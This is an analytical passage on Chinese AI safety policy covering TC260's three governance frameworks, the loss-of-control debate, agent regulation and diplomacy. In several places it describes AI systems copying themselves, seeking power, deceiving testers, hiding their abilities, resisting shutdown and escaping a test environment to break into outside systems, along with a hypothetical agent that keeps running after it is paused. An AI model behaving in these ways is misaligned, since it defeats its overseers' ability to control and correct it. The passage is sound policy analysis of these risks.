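Several of these advisers rely on some version of one argument. Zeng put it most clearly in a 2026 interview with a *People's Daily* commentator, excerpted by China Daily. He said that people would probably find many of a superintelligence's thoughts and actions incomprehensible, and that it would be "therefore less controllable". In its strongest form, the argument runs:

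1. The system is far more intelligent than people.
2. People therefore cannot understand much of its reasoning.
3. They therefore cannot predict what it will do.
4. They therefore cannot control it.

The first three steps are fairly sound. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's next move, because if he could, he would play as well as the grandmaster. He can predict that he will lose, but only because he knows what the grandmaster wants. Perhaps nobody would know what a superintelligence wants.

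The argument that advanced AI would be uncontrollable because it is unpredictable needs more support. People can control something without predicting everything it will do, as long as they know their means of control will work. A hospital board can suspend a surgeon without being able to predict her every action in an operation, and a casino can build a roulette wheel that keeps the ball in without knowing where it will land.

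Part of the trouble is that "control" has more than one meaning. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) notes that "loss of control" has no established definition in Chinese writing on AI, and that authors generally use it for anything short of control. If control means foreseeing every action, an unpredictable machine is uncontrollable by definition, but so is a human surgeon. Officials use "controllable" to mean that people can direct, correct and stop the machine. In that sense, anyone who claims a superintelligence would be uncontrollable has to show that it could not be stopped.

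To show that an AI system could threaten humankind, an argument must establish that the system's aims conflict with people's, that it would resist correction, and that it would have the means to succeed. Zeng's remark about reasons to protect humankind concerns aims, Fang's "right to survive" concerns resistance, and Yao's "new species" concerns means. The argument needs all three, because a hostile system on an isolated computer might be easy to switch off, and a very powerful system might accept correction.

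Zeng could reply that the surgeon is a misleading example because the board is about as intelligent as she is. Engineers build barriers against the escape routes they can imagine, and a more intelligent system may find another. This makes any barrier less trustworthy, but some don't depend on outwitting the system. For example, cutting the electricity stops any program, as long as people still control the supply.

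Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who thinks advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, pointed out in 2020 that nobody had formally established that people can control AGI or superintelligence. This is a reason not to build either yet, but it doesn't prove that control is impossible. Full control is also a high standard, which people don't meet with aircraft or cattle. The neural networks that Zhang Bo describes as fragile are unpredictable too, yet people switch them off every day. Yampolskiy's argument therefore supports Zeng's wording, "less controllable", which is enough to justify tests and red lines.

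### How advice reaches officials

Advisers influence official policy most directly through expert committees. The committee that Xue chairs for the science ministry told developers in its 2021 ethical norms to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The advisers wrote this official text themselves, though it was not binding.

The national academies also commission studies. The engineering academy's project produced the AGI paper. An ethics project at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* (Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu, 2021), which recommends a mix of education, ethical norms, technical tools, law and international cooperation. Wu Hequan, a member of the engineering academy, discussed the risks of AI agents in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

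Politburo lectures reach China's most powerful officials, but outsiders learn little about what is said. The published summary of the 2018 session, for example, doesn't show whether Gao Wen raised the risks of AGI. The lectures can also help experts, who can later cite Xi's remarks as a reason to study AI risks. A white paper on AI security standards, translated by CSET (2020), opens by quoting what Xi said about "potential risks" at the 2018 session.

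Standards bodies and industry groups turn advice into procedures. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers from several countries promised to set risk thresholds for their models. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. An industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then wrote Chinese commitments, which seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent.

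Ideas also travelled through meetings with foreign scientists. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in convening the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. The statement appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories, who included Zeng and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, asked governments to:

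- register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies;
- monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers;
- set red lines and shut down at once any system that crosses them, with all its copies;
- make developers of the most advanced models show regulators, during training and before release, that their systems will not cross the red lines.

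They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budget on safety. In the English text, they say they believe AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, but the Chinese text uses 将 ("will"). The Chinese version is therefore more alarming, although a sceptic might expect Chinese scientists to sound more alarmed for foreigners than at home.

After Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, some of the same people wanted a Chinese counterpart. Singer and colleagues describe rumours, rival bids in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent the institute before any official one existed. The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Xue introduced it at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and Yao gave the keynote, according to *AI Safety in China #19*.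 The PDF of a MIRI memo wrongly dates the founding to June, but the web version has February.

CnAISDA is a network of existing universities, laboratories and ministry research centres. Fu said that this form let everyone take part. It also spared the government from choosing among rival institutions. In June 2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Some members test models, but the association itself mainly represents China abroad. Fu said it had government support but did not name the department. "Safety" comes before "development" in the English name and after it in the Chinese name.

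The English and Chinese versions of its founding statement also differ. In the English version, the members say they want to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks", while in the Chinese they call only for early warning (预警) about such systems. The English version commits them to more, because testers can measure a model against a threshold.

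### Do the advisers speak for the state?

Chinese scientists and policy advisers do not speak for the government, except when they write for an official committee. They avoid contradicting settled Party policy but have considerable freedom on questions the leadership has not decided. Many of their warnings come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so they are probably not meant to impress foreigners, though some speakers may just want to look farsighted.

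Foreign readers can give such statements too much weight. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, who wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". "China" in that sentence could refer to Yao, a censor or Xi. A better test is which of the advisers' ideas later appeared in official texts.

| Advisers' idea | What appeared in official texts |
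|---|---|
| Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence (2019) | Research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI", in the national principles three weeks later |
| Human control of AI at all times | The 2021 ethical norms, and a speech by Xi in July 2026 |
| Early warning about catastrophic AI systems (CnAISDA, February 2025) | Risk warning and emergency response, at the Politburo session of April 2025 |
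| Registration of all models above a level of capability (2023) | Registration of public services that can influence opinion |
| A third of AI research spending on safety (2023) | No such requirement in the main AI rules |
| A pause in training the most capable models (2023) | No such requirement in the main AI rules |

A match between advisers' proposals and official policy does not prove that the advisers influenced it. The State Council had already asked for early warning in 2017, so Xi could have got the idea from somewhere other than CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues suggest only that CnAISDA "may be influencing" the leadership, and they think Beijing backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The evidence of influence is stronger for 2019, because Zeng belonged to the national committee and had just drafted a similar clause. However, the committee left out the words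 "AGI" and "superintelligence".

Officials mostly adopted the advisers' general proposals for research, monitoring or human control, and left out those that would have required developers to stop work or spend a fixed share of their budget on safety. After the Third Plenum of July 2024, for example, an official in Jiangsu province called in the *People's Daily* for research on frontier safety technology and on the controllability of large general-purpose models.

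In 2025 a senior legal scholar proposed giving a central authority the power to pause dangerous AI systems. Officials can already stop services and research that break the rules, so the new power would matter most when a company was training a dangerous model for its own use without breaking any rules.

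## How loss of human control became a named risk

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee ordered officials to set up oversight systems for AI safety, but did not mention the risk of AI escaping human control. TC260 described that risk less than two months later, in the first of three yearly AI Safety Governance Frameworks, but listed it last among the risks. By the summer of 2026 Xi Jinping was saying that AI must always stay under human control, and the CAC had made loss of control part of its policy on AI agents. Only a mandatory safety standard for agents would bind every company within its scope, and in September 2026 China was still in the early stages of drafting one.

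### The plenum's order

The Third Plenum put its line on AI in the public security section of its decision. Officials in this field prepare for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents, so AI became another hazard to prepare for, in addition to being an industry to promote. The decision set a 2029 deadline for its reforms but did not specify the AI hazards.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) says the committee wrote it to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Xinhua gave the same reason for versions 1.0 and 2.0 when it reported the release of 3.0. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024, after the plenum, but its drafters had probably started before the plenum met.

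The three versions differ most in where they place the risk and how soon they expect it:

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | The same three, with separate headings for agents and robots |
| Escape from control | Last of the ethical risks, "in the future" | The same scenario, after a sudden "leap" in intelligence | A derivative risk, with related behaviour also listed as a fault of today's models |
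| Guiding principles | Four, none about loss of control | A fifth on preventing loss of control | The fifth starts with agents |
| Main safeguard | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human final decision, circuit breakers | Identities, narrow permissions and human approval for agents |

### Version 1.0: a risk for the future

In 2024, version 1.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework sorted AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks, such as opaque models, poisoned data and flawed software, come from the technology itself. Application risks come from its use, and TC260 divided them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes a third class, derivative risks, to version 1.0, but TC260 added that class only in 2025.

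"Loss of control" first appears in version 1.0 as an ordinary malfunction. Under real-world risks, TC260 mentions systems in transport, energy or medicine that go out of control because somebody misuses or attacks them. The last of the ethical risks is a more alarming scenario in which an AI system acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks outside power and tries to seize control from humans.

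Tsinghua CISS distinguishes two senses of the Chinese word 失控 that fit these passages. The first is that something stops working by the rules or as people want, and the second is that people lose the ability to manage it. A lift that stops between floors is out of control only in the first sense, because an engineer can still switch it off.

TC260 described the ethical risk more firmly in English than in Chinese. In English, it wrote that "there is a risk" of all this happening. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, paraphrases the Chinese as "could not be ruled out".

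Self-awareness is an odd middle step in the scenario, because computer worms already take over other people's machines and copy themselves without being aware of anything. TC260 seems to have assumed that a system would have to become something like a person before it would seek power.

TC260 matched each risk with technical countermeasures, but its only one for uncontrollable AI was that systems in government departments, critical infrastructure and public safety should have efficient emergency controls. The same measure was part of its remedy for changing views on "employment, fertility, and education", where emergency controls would be of little use. It also would not apply to a model that copied itself inside a laboratory before being deployed in any of those areas.

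TC260 asked developers to test their models regularly, try them out in isolated environments, find effective alignment methods and keep commercial products able to return to an earlier version. It did not ask them to test for self-copying or power-seeking. It gave its clearest instruction to keep AI "subject to human control" to users in key sectors, such as hospitals, rather than to developers.

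TC260 also proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", which it did not quantify. Yao, Zeng and their foreign colleagues had asked for a similar measure at Ditchley Park in 2023.

### In what sense was it first?

The Straits Times reports that China first included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in this framework, but Chinese officials had already mentioned the danger. Zhang Jun told the Security Council in 2023 that governments should prevent "risks beyond human control". Half a year before the framework, TC260 itself told chatbot providers to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself.

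Zhang had named an outcome without describing how it would come about, and TC260's chatbot document had named worrying abilities without saying what they might lead to. Framework 1.0 linked those abilities to the outcome, listed it as a separate risk and assigned it a countermeasure, though a weak one. The claim to be first is therefore correct about the scenario, but the concern had been raised before.

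### Version 2.0: a sudden leap

China's national computer emergency response centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, which came out on 15 September 2025. The new third class, derivative risks, covers wider effects such as job losses and the strain that data centres put on electricity, land and water.

The revised version kept the 2024 scenario but changed how it begins. In China Daily's translation, AI may experience "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" and then acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. In the 2024 version, the danger came from "fast development", which people can watch as it happens. If a model improves in small steps, a tester who examined the last version knows roughly what to expect from the next. After a leap, earlier results are little help in predicting what the model will do. Officials who planned to learn from small early accidents may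 not get any, so they would need safeguards in place beforehand.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes two such safeguards. An appendix on trustworthy AI starts with human control and calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. The drafters also wanted "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations". A circuit breaker normally cuts a system off automatically when something passes a limit that an engineer chose in advance, while one-click control depends on somebody watching and being willing to click.

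Version 2.0 also has a new guiding principle on "preventing loss of control". In an explanation later posted on the CAC's website, an expert said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development, including AI "breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in another commentary that version 2.0 had brought existential risks into policy considerations. Sheehan and Singer treat such commentaries as useful but imperfect evidence of what regulators will do.

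Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to mean losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, rather than over an AI system. The danger is that terrorists could gain this knowledge. One remedy is to keep sensitive material out of the training data, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024.

### Five levels of risk

In 2025 TC260 also began to grade risks. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on what the system is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it.

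Two of these factors concern use, which could be a problem for a dangerous model that nobody outside the laboratory is using. Suppose officials score each factor from 1 to 5. These scores are invented:

| System | Intelligence | Use | Scale | Sum | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful model, not released | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Simple shopping assistant with 100 million users | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 |

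The shopping assistant counts as riskier than the powerful model if officials add up the scores, and as equally risky if they use only the highest score. For loss of control, it would make more sense to let a high intelligence score determine the rating by itself, because a system that can copy itself may not stay at a small scale.

Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "a bit bureaucratic", but note that it is meant for each industry's regulators to adapt. A transport regulator, for example, would have to decide what "extremely serious" means for a self-driving lorry.

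### Version 3.0: a fault in today's models

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The main drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that it already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. TC260 calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's foresight and control.

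In 2025, TC260 described the leap as something that might happen one day. It now describes an acceleration that has already begun, and leaves open only whether people will keep control. Acceleration also poses a different problem from a leap, because each step may be small and visible while the time to react keeps shrinking.

Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each later generation takes a fifth less time than the one before. Officials who revise their framework once a year would face one new generation in each of the first two years, two in the third and three in the fourth. These numbers are only illustrative, but a yearly revision that was quick enough in 2024 might not remain so if development speeds up.

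A less noticed change is in the list of inherent risks. Under "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), TC260 warns that a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round safety protections, deceive testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. In 2024 TC260 described the unauthorised acquisition of resources as the start of a distant ethical risk, but it now lists it as a fault of the model, alongside invented facts.

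The motive has changed too. TC260 says the model may do these things "to complete a task or goal", so it needs neither self-awareness nor a wish for power. A later passage describes an agent with a legitimate task that oversteps the rules, forms an intention to attack a computer system and carries out the attack by itself. This is much closer to the scientists' reasoning than the 2024 scenario was. TC260 still lists escape from human control itself among the derivative risks.

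TC260 supports the new item with reports from industry about the models that resisted shutdown and about others that broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores, then entered real outside systems. It does not name a company, but the description fits the July 2026 intrusion in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had called for particular vigilance about the same kind of behaviour, according to Outlook India.

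Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks that American companies were debating. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column published in The Korea Times, quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to experience those risks too. Chinese developers may already face such risks, as the same column reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation.

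Such behaviour also weakens the evidence regulators rely on. TC260 says it raises new problems for the validity of safety tests and for people's ability to control and interrupt a system.

For agents, TC260 therefore relies heavily on limiting what they can do. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, describes an appendix under which each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person has to approve high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and ends any processes still running. OhmyNews aptly compares this to managing employees from hiring to retirement, since an employer can also limit what new employees may sign without knowing whether they are honest.

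TC260 also wants regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under supervision and officials tolerate some mistakes. This is another example of agile governance, although in the same paragraph TC260 calls for timely action against risks to human survival.

Geopolitechs called version 1.0 a "declaration" and 2.0 an "operational manual". A year later OhmyNews called 3.0 the practical manual and compared 2.0 to the legend on a map. Each version is more detailed than the last, but neither 2.0 nor 3.0 is a manual that a company could follow step by step and know that it had complied.

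### AI in emergency planning

In February 2025 the Party leadership and the State Council published a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which mentions AI safety along with older hazards such as epidemics and cyberattacks. Two months later Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring, warning and emergency response.

TC260 had already asked for emergency plans and drills in 2024, but as a response to flaws in software, computing facilities and supply chains, not to uncontrollable AI. In version 3.0, it put all three of Xi's measures under the principle on preventing loss of control.

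China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which are prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. A hypothetical incident shows what each would involve for AI. A city's water company uses an agent to run its pumps and order repairs. An engineer pauses the agent for maintenance, but it keeps sending commands through an account nobody had closed.

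The company should have dealt with that account before the launch by giving the agent its own identity and a short list of permissions. It should also have decided which actions a person must approve, and practised running the pumps by hand, because staff who have never practised will hesitate to switch the agent off.

The engineer on duty gets a warning when the pumps change speed while the agent is supposed to be idle. She has to work out whether she is looking at a faulty log, a hacker or the agent. If she reports it quickly, as Framework 1.0 asks service providers to do, officials can alert other cities that use the same product. If the agent's commands look like normal ones, she may not notice a problem until a pipe bursts.

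In the response phase, staff cut off the agent's access and run the pumps by hand, and the city sends water lorries if the taps run dry. But if the agent had copied itself to computers elsewhere, switching off the company's machines would not be enough, and the city might have no authority over those other computers.

To recover, the company restores an earlier version, checks every record the agent could have altered and finds out how it kept its access. Officials then decide whether anyone may use the product again. Somebody also has to establish that the agent has really stopped, since people can't see this the way they can see floodwater go down.

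Some of the models in TC260's examples behaved better during tests. Emergency planners are used to hazards such as earthquakes, which are not affected by drills. Drills for AI are still worth holding, mainly because they train the people taking part.

### What Xi added

In April 2025, Xi spoke of the "unprecedented risks and challenges" of AI. Other officials adopted the measures he called for more readily than the word "unprecedented". TC260 included the measures in version 3.0, but the preface uses "unprecedented" to describe the liveliness of innovation.

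In July 2026, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control". He also told the authorities to pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, The Straits Times reports. Xue Lan's committee had already included the demand for human control at all times in the 2021 ethical norms, and TC260 had already named two of its classes of risk "inherent" and "derivative".

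In this case, the wording seems to have passed from technical committees up to the Party's leader. It soon passed down to the foreign ministry, whose spokesman Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that China took seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (ETV Bharat, *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings*, 2026). TC260 sometimes translates the Chinese word for "derivative" as "secondary".

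Xi's support makes it harder for officials to drop the demand for human control, but does not make the demand more precise. It could apply to an autopilot, a chatbot or a superintelligence, and it does not specify which humans should be in control. Two months after the speech, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The models could pose that threat even if they obeyed their operators perfectly.

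### The policy on agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. It names four security risks: data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control". Under the policy, developers should get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. Users should learn which decisions an agent makes by itself and keep the final say over them.

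The word "operational" narrows the concern to agents carrying out tasks. An agent that emptied a company's bank account would qualify even if it threatened no one else. This makes the policy less dramatic than TC260's scenarios but easier to apply, since inspectors can check whether a company can block its own agent.

Giving a human the final say over an agent's actions is harder. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 purchase orders a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take her nearly 17 hours. The company will either hire more people, let her approve orders without reading them, or ask her to check only the risky ones. The appendix to version 3.0 chooses to have people check only risky actions, but somebody then has to decide in advance which actions are risky, and an order that looked routine may contain an unexpected danger.

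The texts on loss of control differ a good deal in legal force:

| Text | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| Third Plenum decision, July 2024 | Yes, for Party members and officials |
| Frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 | No |
| Xi's remarks, 2025 and 2026 | Not as law, but officials must heed them |
| Policy on agents, May 2026 | It directs officials and developers, but it is a guideline and not a set of CAC "measures" |
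| Standard on agents' identities (GB/Z 185-2026) | No; the letters GB/Z mark a guidance document |
| National standard on the safety of agents | It would be mandatory, but drafting has only begun |

Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, told Reuters that the mandatory standard would be the first of its kind in the world. A broader AI law is further off. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, said at a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on AI legislation, which comes before drafting a bill.

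### Does it matter that the frameworks are voluntary?

A company could ignore all three frameworks without breaking a rule. If it did, the scenario of AI seizing control would be a warning that came with no test, like the sentence on long-term risk in the chatbot document.

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, gave the usual answer in a state television interview, 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He said that version 3.0 was not mandatory, but that regulators could use it as a ruler to measure companies, and that companies that followed it would also gain their customers' trust. The history of TC260's chatbot document supports him, since developers had to take that document seriously long before it became a national standard. But it had pass marks that an inspector could check, such as whether a chatbot refused 95% of the forbidden questions,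 and inspectors have no such figure for whether a model is under human control.

Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework from America's standards institute, but expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster. They point out that TC260's plan for carrying out version 1.0 included standards on labelling AI-generated content, which were in force within about a year.

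Labelling was easier to regulate because the CAC had been making rules about synthetic media since 2022, and an inspector can see whether a video has a label. Work on loss of control has moved more slowly. TC260 listed possible standards on it in January 2025, and 20 months later the mandatory standard for agents was still being drafted. The May 2026 policy shows that the agencies that regulate companies had taken up the concern raised in the frameworks. It is weaker evidence that the frameworks caused them to do so, because companies had begun selling agents in large numbers and regulators would have had to respond anyway.

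The evidence that TC260 writes about catastrophe mainly for foreigners seems weak. The Bloomberg column in The Korea Times takes the English edition of version 3.0 as a sign that TC260 was "clearly" aiming at Western audiences, but versions 1.0 and 2.0 also came out in English. Sheehan and Singer judge that version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese officials and companies, partly because TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. TC260 released version 3.0 at the opening of the same annual event.

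The lack of thresholds is the more serious weakness. Even if version 1.0 became law, developers would not know what level of "computing and reasoning capacities" required them to register until somebody chose a number and designed a test for it. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that assessment should combine companies' own tests, outside verification and spot checks by regulators. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. These are all easier to test than whether a model would try to escape.

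## AI safety in Chinese diplomacy

At home, Chinese officials want AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable". The Global AI Governance Initiative, which the foreign ministry wrote for an international audience, adds "equitable". When Chinese diplomats discuss AI safety, they routinely also argue that every state should govern AI within its own borders, that developing countries should have equal access to it, and that no country should restrict another's supply of technology. The last point is mainly an objection to US limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

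A diplomat can defend all three claims on safety grounds. A foreign chatbot may sway a country's voters, so the government will want it to obey local law. A poor country without AI engineers can't check the models it imports, so it needs training and equipment. Scientists who can't see each other's results will repeat each other's mistakes. But all three would serve China's interests even if AI turned out to be harmless, so foreign readers have a reason to distrust the safety language.

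### The initiative, provision by provision

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing in October 2023. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, Zhang (2023) asked the United Nations to circulate it under five General Assembly agenda items: two on sustainable development and one each on information security, biological weapons and the criminal use of computers.

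After an opening about "unpredictable risks", China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes eleven proposals. In this table, "access" includes help with economic development.

| | Proposal | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Develop AI for human well-being while protecting society, and use it against problems such as climate change | Both safety and access |
| 2 | Obey other countries' laws when supplying AI there, and don't use it to manipulate opinion or interfere in their affairs | Sovereignty, with some safety |
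| 3 | Keep AI from terrorists and criminals, and be prudent with military AI | Safety |
| 4 | Give all countries equal rights to develop and use AI, share it as open source, and end exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" | Access |
| 5 | Test AI by level of risk, govern it with agility and keep it under human control | Safety |
| 6 | Protect privacy and personal data | Safety |
| 7 | Avoid bias and discrimination | Safety |
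| 8 | Put ethics first, with reviews and clear responsibilities | Safety |
| 9 | Assess risks, decide by consensus, move gradually and respect national differences | Both safety and access |
| 10 | Use AI itself to prevent AI risks | Safety |
| 11 | Give developing countries more say and more help, and discuss a UN institution to govern AI | Both safety and access |

Six of the eleven proposals concern safety in a broad sense, and only one is purely about access. But the ministry was firmest on access. It wrote that China "opposes" four things. Two of them, ideological blocs and disruption of the supply chain, are in the proposal on equal rights. The other two are political manipulation and the theft of personal data. The ministry did not say it opposed releasing a model that people might be unable to control.

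Some of the proposals also conflict. The ministry wants a "rapid and effective response" to risk, but it also wants countries to decide by consensus and move gradually. If every government has to agree, the response has to wait for the slowest one.

The conflict over open source is harder, because the terrorists whom the ministry wants to stop can also download an open model. Chinese companies argue that openness helps defenders too, and they have at least one good example. According to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models proved less useful. This shows that open models can help after an attack, but it doesn't show that publishing a dangerous model is safe.

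The last proposal best combines safety and access. In it, the ministry asks for help in closing the gaps between countries in both AI and the capacity to govern it. Teaching a regulator in a small country to test chatbots would make that country safer, regardless of China's reasons for funding the training.

### Wu Zhaohui at Bletchley Park

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. The South China Morning Post's *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) called the presence of a Chinese vice-minister a first for Western efforts to manage AI safely.

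Wu told the opening session on 1 November that countries should set up "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Reuters reported that he also said all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size. All of this comes almost word for word from the initiative, so the speech is good evidence of Beijing's agreed position but not of Wu's own views.

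Wu had sounded quite different on 9 June, at an AI conference in Beijing. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* translates a Chinese newspaper's account of that speech. Wu predicted that people and machines would merge their abilities, and that the combination would keep producing new forms of intelligence, including "superintelligence" (超级智能). He said ChatGPT had brought general AI closer and was leading a new industrial revolution. He expected it to change how people divide intellectual work, remake search and advertising, and cut the cost of production. He also said that countries or companies with an advantage in computing power, algorithms and data might control future development.

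In the English translation, the new forms of intelligence will create value "but also become increasingly disruptive", which sounds like a warning, though the Chinese text has no "but". Wu was listing two attractions, since 颠覆 ("disruptive") is often praise in Chinese business writing, as it is in Silicon Valley. He came closest to mentioning danger in a closing phrase about "opportunities and challenges".

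In June, Wu told a Chinese audience that he hoped for superintelligence, and in November he asked foreigners to keep AI under human control. The difference may not show that safety was a message only for foreign audiences. The June account comes from a business newspaper, whose reporter may have left out whatever Wu said about risk. The initiative also appeared between the two speeches, so by November he had an approved text to follow. And Xue Lan's committee had already put the call for human control in China's own ethical norms two years earlier.

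China also accepted some strong language from other governments. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China, and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They mentioned "unintended issues of control" and said that the models' abilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". China's own initiative does not mention catastrophe. The governments used "unforeseen risks" only about manipulated and deceptive content, even though this was already one of the better-understood problems.

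The declaration included milder forms of two of China's three other claims. The governments accepted that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances", which leaves room for sovereignty, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their AI. Brazil, India, Kenya and others also attended, so China may not have been responsible for either. The declaration left out the third claim, the complaint about technology controls. China agreed to the text anyway, but it gave up little by doing so, because the declaration committed nobody to specific action.

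Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the delegation had promoted the initiative and urged a larger role for developing countries, but did not mention Wu's line about human control.

### What 794 speeches were about

For *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), of the University of Lodz in Poland, collected 794 Chinese-language speeches that China's diplomats gave at the United Nations in 2024 and 2025. They used text-analysis software to label passages with seven themes, including AI, and then counted how often AI appeared in the same passage as each of the other six.

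| Theme | Share of all labelled passages | Share of AI's pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 32.7% | 40.0% |
| Society | 22.9% | 8.7% |
| Security | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Governance | 7.6% | 29.4% |
| Economy | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| AI | 3.8% | – |
| Hegemony and the West | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło conclude that China presents AI chiefly as a means of development, but Chinese diplomats talk about development whatever the subject. A rough comparison of the two columns suggests that governance sets AI apart, since its share is almost four times as large when AI comes up. The share of security falls by nearly half. That category also covers military matters, so the figures don't measure how often diplomats were worried about accidents or loss of control.

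Complaints about the West rarely came up in the same passage as AI. There were seven such pairings out of 412, and counting mentions of the United States added one more. This is some evidence against the view that Chinese talk of AI is mostly an attack on Washington. But a rare complaint can still matter. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in September 2024 that AI must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony, and one such statement from him carries more weight than many from junior diplomats.

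Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło found that the diplomats' speeches left out surveillance and algorithmic control inside China, data crossing borders, the dominance of private companies, and intellectual property. The diplomats also said little about how anyone would enforce the principles they proposed. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło call this vagueness deliberate, because it lets China gather support without committing itself to legal standards. They may be right, but a count of themes can't establish intent. They also did not compare China with other countries, whose diplomats presumably avoid awkward subjects too.

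China has put more work into access to AI than into enforcement. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on helping countries build their AI capacity. Within two months, China and the UN Secretariat held a workshop in Shanghai with participants from nearly 40 countries. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło point out that such workshops may also win future customers for Chinese technology.

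### The talks with Washington

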